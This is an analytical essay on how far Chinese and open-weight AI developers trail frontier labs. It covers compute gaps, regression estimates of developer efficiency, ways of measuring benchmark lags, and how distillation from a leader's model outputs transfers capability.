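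Epoch AI also doubt that replicating the leader's methods could make up for a tenfold gap. They cite an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology do 10% more research. If the same relation held for much bigger changes, ten times as much research by others would raise the firm's value by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Nobody knows whether it does, and Epoch AI acknowledge that market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, so the estimate gives only some reason to doubt that ordinary spillovers are worth a factor of ten.

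Copying a method can't offset a smaller training run, because at best it makes the follower as efficient as the leader. It can make up for a smaller research budget by letting the follower skip some experiments, but Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that followers still run many of their own.

Training on the leader's outputs is the most promising of the three, because the follower has a better model to learn from and the leader doesn't. Epoch AI think it could make a follower's compute several times as effective, and more so on a narrow set of tests. They call the evidence patchy and note that a much smaller model can't absorb everything its teacher can do, that the leader can withhold its best models, and that the follower probably still has to run large-scale RL itself. Their "weak" guess is that training on outputs narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

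Taking all three together, they conclude that followers probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though they don't rule it out. Most of this is informed judgement. The best statistical evidence comes from a group at MIT.

### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, using this regression:

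ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. They calculated the training compute, c, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, and they call it the developer's "secret sauce". The term ε captures whatever is specific to a single model.

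They found that β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would take a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. Between the first period and the last, δ rose by 0.69, which means shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient (10 to the power 0.69/0.79).

Developers differed by much more. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a group of small developers did, Microsoft 60.5 times as much and Nvidia about 61 times. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

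Mertens and colleagues then asked what contributed to the rise in the best score and to the fall in the compute needed for a modest score. The table gives each factor's contribution in log-odds.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B |
| Scores | 30.2% and 84.6% | 16.6% and 18.0% |
| Change in training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
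| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, the extra compute alone would account for more than the whole improvement. They calculate that compute explained 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of the performance of the best late one, which they round to 80–90%. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. But among small models, better methods made up for a large cut in compute.

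The frontier result is easy to over-read because it covers two years in which the best models' compute rose 5,000-fold, and no follower faces a gap that large. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute loses 0.79 in log-odds. The study found differences between developers, and between models from the same developer, that are large enough to offset that loss. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times more compute added 0.47 rather than 0.79, so the return to compute looks smaller at that scale.

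The study also provides little evidence on whether the leaders have better methods than their followers. Its estimate for OpenAI is a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the range within one standard error is about 1.4-fold to 79-fold.

The compute figures for large closed models are also outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 matters a lot. GPT-4.5 looks inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression, and an overestimate of its compute would have the same effect. If the estimate were ten times too high and β stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which would still be the largest. When Mertens and colleagues dropped all the models whose compute came from this source, compute remained the main driver at the frontier, and a separate test on hard mathematics problems gave similar results. However, the data stop in March 2025 and cover almost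 none of the period in which developers have spent heavily on RL.

### What is in the secret sauce

Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" as anything that lets a developer do better with the same compute, including good datasets and teacher models as well as methods the developer worked out itself. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs therefore looks efficient, because the formula counts the student's parameters and tokens but not the compute used to train the teacher.

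This probably explains part of Microsoft's score. Its best-known small models in these years were the Phi family. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say that the earlier Phi models "largely *distill*" the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. They also report that Phi-4 clearly beat GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions, and they credit their own ways of generating data and refining the model, so distillation isn't the whole explanation. Nvidia's result has a similar problem, because the company made Minitron 4B, the efficient small model in the table, by cutting down a larger model and using that model as a teacher. Nobody has worked out how much of either company's 60-fold advantage came from teacher models.

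The data also include many fine-tuned versions of the same models, with the 809 entries drawing heavily on 211 base models. Where developers did not report the text used for fine-tuning, Mertens and colleagues counted only the computing power used to train the base model. A developer who cheaply improved an open model with another model's outputs, and did not report that text, would therefore seem to have used no extra computing power.

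So the large developer effects partly reflect copying. They fit the claim that copying is powerful below the frontier, where the student model has a better teacher. According to figures that Osmonbekov quotes from the measurement company Larridin, recent Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

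### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese developers' computing power range from under 4 to 100, mostly because they compare different things. For whole countries, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including Chinese-made chips, at about 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, uses nine to one.

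Estimates of the gap between individual companies vary more widely. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought American labs had 10 to 100 times as much. Unless Lin is right, Epoch AI's tenfold comparison overstates the gap for a company as large as Alibaba, because it uses two of the smaller Chinese developers.

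Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using compute equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (range about 1.3 to 2.2 million), while Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. It also estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. OpenAI alone may have been using nearly as much compute as all of China had, although the smuggling estimate could be off by more than a factor of two.

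Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that an American agency began to map how they legally rent Nvidia chips overseas after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A rule in November closed this loophole. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group study of American technology controls, estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap between the countries from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the gap could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the gap would fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

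Parrack's ratio is a problem for the compute view. If the gap in compute between companies is only 3.5 times, and training on outputs is worth a several-fold increase in compute, Chinese developers should already have caught up. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Perhaps outputs are worth less than Epoch AI guess, or the Chinese companies nearest the frontier have less compute than Parrack assumes. The leaders may also have better methods, in which case compute doesn't fully explain their lead.

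### What follows if compute decides

If the view is right, leakage sets how far behind a follower is at a given level of compute, and relative compute sets whether the gap grows. A simple formula makes this easier to see:

lag in years = log(R / k) / log(g)

A developer's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, k is the factor by which copying multiplies the follower's effective compute, and g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If its methods also became three times as efficient each year, g is 12.

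A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no benefit from copying would be about 11 months behind. If copying made its compute go four times as far, the lag would be 4.4 months. A follower can therefore have much less compute and still be only months behind, because the leader's own effective compute was far lower a few months earlier. The formula treats total compute as if it all went into one model, so these lags are only rough estimates.

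If the leader's compute keeps quadrupling each year while the follower's only triples, after three years R rises from 10 to about 24 and the lag grows from 4.4 to 8.6 months, even though the follower copies as well as before. To hold the lag steady, k would have to rise from 4 to about 9.5. Each doubling of R adds a little over three months to the lag.

Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the compute gap has stayed about the same in recent years and that this is why Chinese developers haven't fallen far behind. A steady lag is weak evidence for this, since steady leakage would also produce one. A sharp change in relative compute would be a better test, and tighter controls may soon cause one. But those controls are arriving together with measures against distillation, so if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which caused it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models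 may fall behind*, warned in November that the two could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has called for both.

Compute is a weaker predictor of which companies lead when all of them have plenty of it. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab was using about 1.0 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with widely overlapping ranges for the two estimates. Of the two, only Anthropic has been among the leaders in 2026. A developer seems to need a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but having that much doesn't guarantee that it will.

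Epoch AI accept that once AI does much of the research, the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays fixed. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute could make research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments and researchers running in parallel don't speed it up in proportion. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage, so a tenfold advantage would make research about three times as fast. In that case, the compute view largely matches the view that a leader can outrun its imitators, except that the advantage comes from chips, which are harder to copy than secrets.

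### The reply from reasoning models

The strongest evidence against the compute view came after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning improved efficiency more than most other innovations, and several followers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If that guess is about right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute, a gap that Epoch AI doubt copying can bridge.

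They answer that innovations this large are rare, and that a company with plenty of compute made this one. Timing probably helped as well. Matching a new method takes the least compute before anyone has scaled it up, and the leader can later apply it on a larger scale. R1 shows that a follower can copy a big discovery on a small budget, but DeepSeek didn't overtake OpenAI by doing so.

Mertens and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, and their data don't cover the compute that such models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Ten early models are little evidence of what happened once developers began to spend heavily on RL. If large gains in that period also came from methods that take little compute to apply, followers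 with little compute have better prospects than Epoch AI expect.

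## How far behind the followers are

Followers have stayed months behind the leaders for several years, without catching up for good or falling years behind. All three views have to explain this. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, and figures published for 2026 range from under two months to about ten.

### Working out a lag

Moonshot released its Kimi K2.6 model on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 151.6. We measure its lag from the date a leader first released a model that scored at least as high. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell just short at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first to score high enough, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came 153 days later, so its lag was 5.0 months.

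This rule measures the lag from a model that was better than Kimi K2.6, so it tends to give a low figure. Measuring from GPT-5, which was slightly worse than Kimi K2.6, gives 8.4 months. A straight line between the two models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

The scores are uncertain too. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and its top end is above the score of every model Epoch AI had scored by that date. The ranges for other recent models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that the scores share much of their error. If so, the error partly cancels out when we compare two models.

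The capability gap is instead measured against the best model available on the same day. That was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap rose to almost 8 points.

### Lags on different tests

Averages smooth out some of these jumps. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months and about 7 points on average. By May 2026 the figures were four months and 8 points.

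The apparent slow widening of the gap is unreliable because the points aren't comparable. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3, for example, was almost 6 points below GPT-5 in the October data but less than 3 points below it in the May data. A one-month change in the lag is also small compared with the differences between counting rules.

Lags on particular skills tend to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

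Followers also look closer to the leaders on benchmarks whose questions are public. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model doing the same. From about 110 such crossings, it estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar split in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran in April 2026 on tests it had chosen in advance. According to the results in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of the scores.

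| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

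Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro did badly on the hacking test even though that test's problems are public. The mathematics test is also too easy to separate the best models. CAISI combined all its results into a single ability score, much as the ECI does. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's, a difference that barely shows in the first two rows of the table.

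CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were catching up in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

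*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. It finds that this time roughly halved with each era. In the reasoning era it was 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

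The trend covers only three eras, and the last figure depends on which model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which is about 70% of 8.5 months rather than half. The measure also stops once a follower matches the era's first model, and by then the leaders have released better ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader opens a new gap in each era and the others then close it.

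### The United States and China since 2023

Chinese developers were furthest behind in 2023, when even the best open models, which were American, were well short of the leaders. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on the SemiAnalysis composite for that era, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. Chinese open models were further behind than Meta's.

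The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The forum analysis puts it at 4.3 months, because R1 came out that long after o1-preview and passed several of the same score thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues put it at 8.5 months, because the first R1 was still 12 points short on the SemiAnalysis composite. The forum analysis found that the lag has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

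News reports in 2026 often gave the opposite impression. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance had fallen to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Percentages like these can mislead when scores are near the top of a scale. A model that gets 90% on a test is only about 6% below one that gets 96%, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

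Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, came closest to the leaders. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) shows how some people received it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models a score out of 100 on its Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed these results that week:

| Model | Developer | Score |
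|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, both among Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

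Results on single skills differed even more. Kimi K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites, but The Decoder reported that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where some American models came close to 90%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall. He added that this was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each month.

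Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

Part of that increase comes from a change in the test. The current version of the index gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions. Artificial Analysis had also changed the index earlier in the year. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April, but in July the firm wrote that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 before June, which can't be true on the April scale.

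But new models also widened the gap. In just over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, so the difference grew from 12 points to 18. This is strong evidence that the leaders pulled ahead in late 2026, at least for a while. We can't calculate the lag from these scores, because it depends on when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version.

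### Lags between American companies

American companies also trail one another, sometimes by as much as Chinese companies trail them. The table applies the rule from the Kimi K2.6 example to Epoch AI's scores from May 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | First rival to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 147.2 | OpenAI's o3, 16 April 2025 | 5.5 months |
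| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, same day | none |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2.0 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 1.8 months |

Some of these scores differ by only a fraction of a point, so the exact lags mean little. Still, Anthropic was apparently as far behind in September 2025 as open-weight models usually are. About six months later it launched Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, higher than any OpenAI model released by then. A developer that is five months behind can therefore still catch up.

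A developer's lag on an overall index may reflect what it chose to focus on, and may not mean that it is worse at what it cares about. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Anthropic never tried very hard to top the reasoning benchmarks, because it was turning Claude into a coding agent.

### Which way the errors run

Several biases make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, or fail to remove the actual questions from their training data. They also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. Leading developers do some of this too, but the difference between scores on public and private tests suggests followers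 gain more from it.

Other biases make followers look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A leader may also have seen a supposedly private test, as OpenAI did with problems from FrontierMath. And testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold first by luck.

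Release dates understate the lead when the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, as is usually the case. The corrected lag is the lag between release dates plus the leader's delay minus the follower's delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, it took 114 days, or 3.7 months, to offer the public Fable 5. If a follower trails a leader with that same delay by five months on release dates, and takes one month to release its own model, the real lag is 7.7 months.

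A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows daily until it releases a better one. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on its first day. If no follower had released a better model by mid-June, the lag would have been nearly seven months. Studies that measure lag only on release days therefore find shorter lags than a customer would experience on an average day.

The labels "open" and "Chinese" are poor stand-ins for "follower". Comparing open models with closed ones leaves out followers that keep their weights private, such as Meta with Muse Spark. Comparing countries groups Meta with the leaders, although its best model in July scored 6 points below Kimi K3 and the same as GLM-5.2. Meta's compute at the end of 2025 was close to Anthropic's. An index of "Chinese" models therefore mixes the effects of being a follower with those of having few chips, and an index of "open"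 models mixes the effects of being a follower with those of a decision about how to sell the product.

After allowing for these biases, a reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese and open-weight models were about five to eight months behind in mid-2026. They were closer on popular programming tasks and further behind on private tests and advanced mathematics. Evidence since then suggests a longer lag, but it covers too short a time to revise the estimate with much confidence.

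### What a steady lag can show

Lags of this size count against two extreme positions. Leaks have not been fast enough for followers to catch up overall, and until mid-2026 no leader had built a lead of years. A steady lag between those extremes is compatible with all three views.

Steady leakage would produce a constant lag, and so would a constant compute gap. A follower that learned nothing from anyone could also stay six months behind because it started later and its researchers were as good as the leader's. Some analysts credit distillation for the recent convergence, but we can't tell from the lag whether they are right.

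Competition can also bring scores together without copying. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) present a model in which developers divide their investment among several skills to beat their rivals. If each further improvement in a skill takes more investment than the last, developers that are behind gain more from the same spending, and the scores at the top of the leaderboard move closer together. In user preference data, Raman and colleagues found that developers did improve more in the categories where they trailed, while keeping some of their particular strengths.

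Finally, the calendar lag reacts slowly when a leader speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months behind, both sides progress at the same pace, and then only the leader doubles its pace. For the next six months, the follower passes through levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so the measured lag stays at six months while the capability gap doubles. The lag then starts to grow, reaching nine months one year after the speed-up.

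A forecast can give earlier warning of a growing lag. Using trends up to July 2026, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. The wide gap in December could likewise be the first sign of a longer lag, or it could reflect a cluster of American releases that Chinese developers will soon match. The date when a Chinese model matches Fable 5.2 will show which explanation is right.

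## How training on another model's outputs works and what it transfers

Distillation experiments can at least show what one model gains from training on another's outputs, though we can't tell from lags what followers learned from the leaders. Developers use four main distillation methods, which differ in what the teacher model supplies to the student.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Access the follower needs |
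|---|---|---|
| Strict distillation | a probability for every possible next word | the teacher's weights, or a service that returns full probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on answers | finished answers | an ordinary account |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | answers with the steps that led to them | an open-weight teacher, or a service that reveals its traces |
| On-policy distillation | a probability for each word the student wrote | the teacher's weights, or a service that scores submitted text |

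### Strict distillation

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large network, or the average of several, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They noticed that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW almost no chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot.

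A network assigns each possible answer a raw score, z, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so the unlikely answers become easier to see. Suppose a teacher has to continue the phrase "The vet examined the", and only three words are possible:

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
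|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% |
| cat | 4 | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| car | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The student trains to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − w log q(correct)

In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at the high temperature. The second term is the ordinary training loss at a temperature of 1, with a small weight, w. The factor T² keeps the corrections from the first term from shrinking as the temperature rises.

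Two students might both give "dog" 87.9%, but one matches the teacher's probabilities for the other words while the other has those for "cat" and "car" swapped. If the next word in the training text is "dog", ordinary training penalises them equally. At T = 2, however, the sum in the first term is 0.71 for the first student and 1.16 for the second. Training to reduce this sum teaches the second student that "cat" is more likely than "car" in a sentence about a vet, even though the example contains neither word.

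On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated which ones resemble a 3.

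A follower can rarely use strict distillation on a closed model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information it requires. Developers therefore mainly use strict distillation to shrink their own models or to learn from open-weight ones.

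### When a teacher beats ordinary training

Even with full access, a teacher isn't always worth having. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model by its loss on real text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

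L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's.

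A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the factor that multiplies the last bracket, because a more capable teacher is harder to mimic. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to use all its compute on the student.

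A follower meets the second condition easily, because the leader has already paid to train the teacher. The first condition is harder to judge for frontier models, which are far larger than any in the experiments. The formula describes pretraining with the teacher's full probabilities, so it applies directly only to followers with an open-weight teacher.

### Fine-tuning on answers

Anyone with an account can send a model questions, save the answers and use them for SFT. The student trains to predict each word of the answer, as it would with human-written text. This gives it less information per word than strict distillation. In the example, the student would see "dog" about 88 times in 100 and "car" about once in 460, so it would need many samples to estimate the probabilities that strict distillation provides directly.

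In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources and fine-tuned their own models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens.

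In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators did no better than their starting models on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, and training on more imitation data didn't help.

The fine-tuned models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The starting model wrote a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After fine-tuning, the figure was 81%, almost the rate at which ChatGPT agreed with itself on a second try. The fine-tuned models' answers sounded confident and looked well organised, which fooled people who didn't check the facts.

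Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in the Natural Questions test. The 13-billion-parameter model got 20% of the test right before imitation training, 15% after training on the broad data, and 27% after training on the narrow data. ChatGPT got 31%.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data. The paper predicted that companies whose lead came from data, compute or better algorithms would be fairly safe from imitators. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the student models were weak by later standards and the imitation data contained few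 worked solutions.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but a reasoning trace shows how to reach it, often over thousands of words that include checks and false starts. A student model that trains on traces can therefore learn a procedure and use it on new problems.

DeepSeek showed how well this works in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned existing open models on them, without using reinforcement learning on these students. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by R1 and by four students built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

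| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself (671 billion) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A student model's size matters most on hard problems. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only about a quarter of its score in programming. Still, it solved three times as many AIME problems as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable model overall that did not write long reasoning traces. GPT-4o scored 49.9% on the science questions, well ahead of the smallest student.

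DeepSeek also compared distillation with RL. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and did better on every other test. For a follower with a suitable teacher, distilling a small model took less compute and worked better than training it with RL.

Other groups trained better students than DeepSeek's without a better teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to choose questions and generate traces. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the final dataset of 1.2 million examples averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's student of that size, though the two started from different versions of Qwen. A student trained with an early recipe of 17,000 examples scored 14.3%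 on AIME 2024, and the final student scored 69.0%.

Some of their findings were unexpected. Taking 16 answers to the same question worked well to enlarge the dataset, and throwing out wrong answers made no significant difference. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that does worse than R1 on the tests in question. A follower with access to a teacher's outputs therefore still has to run some experiments to find out how to use them.

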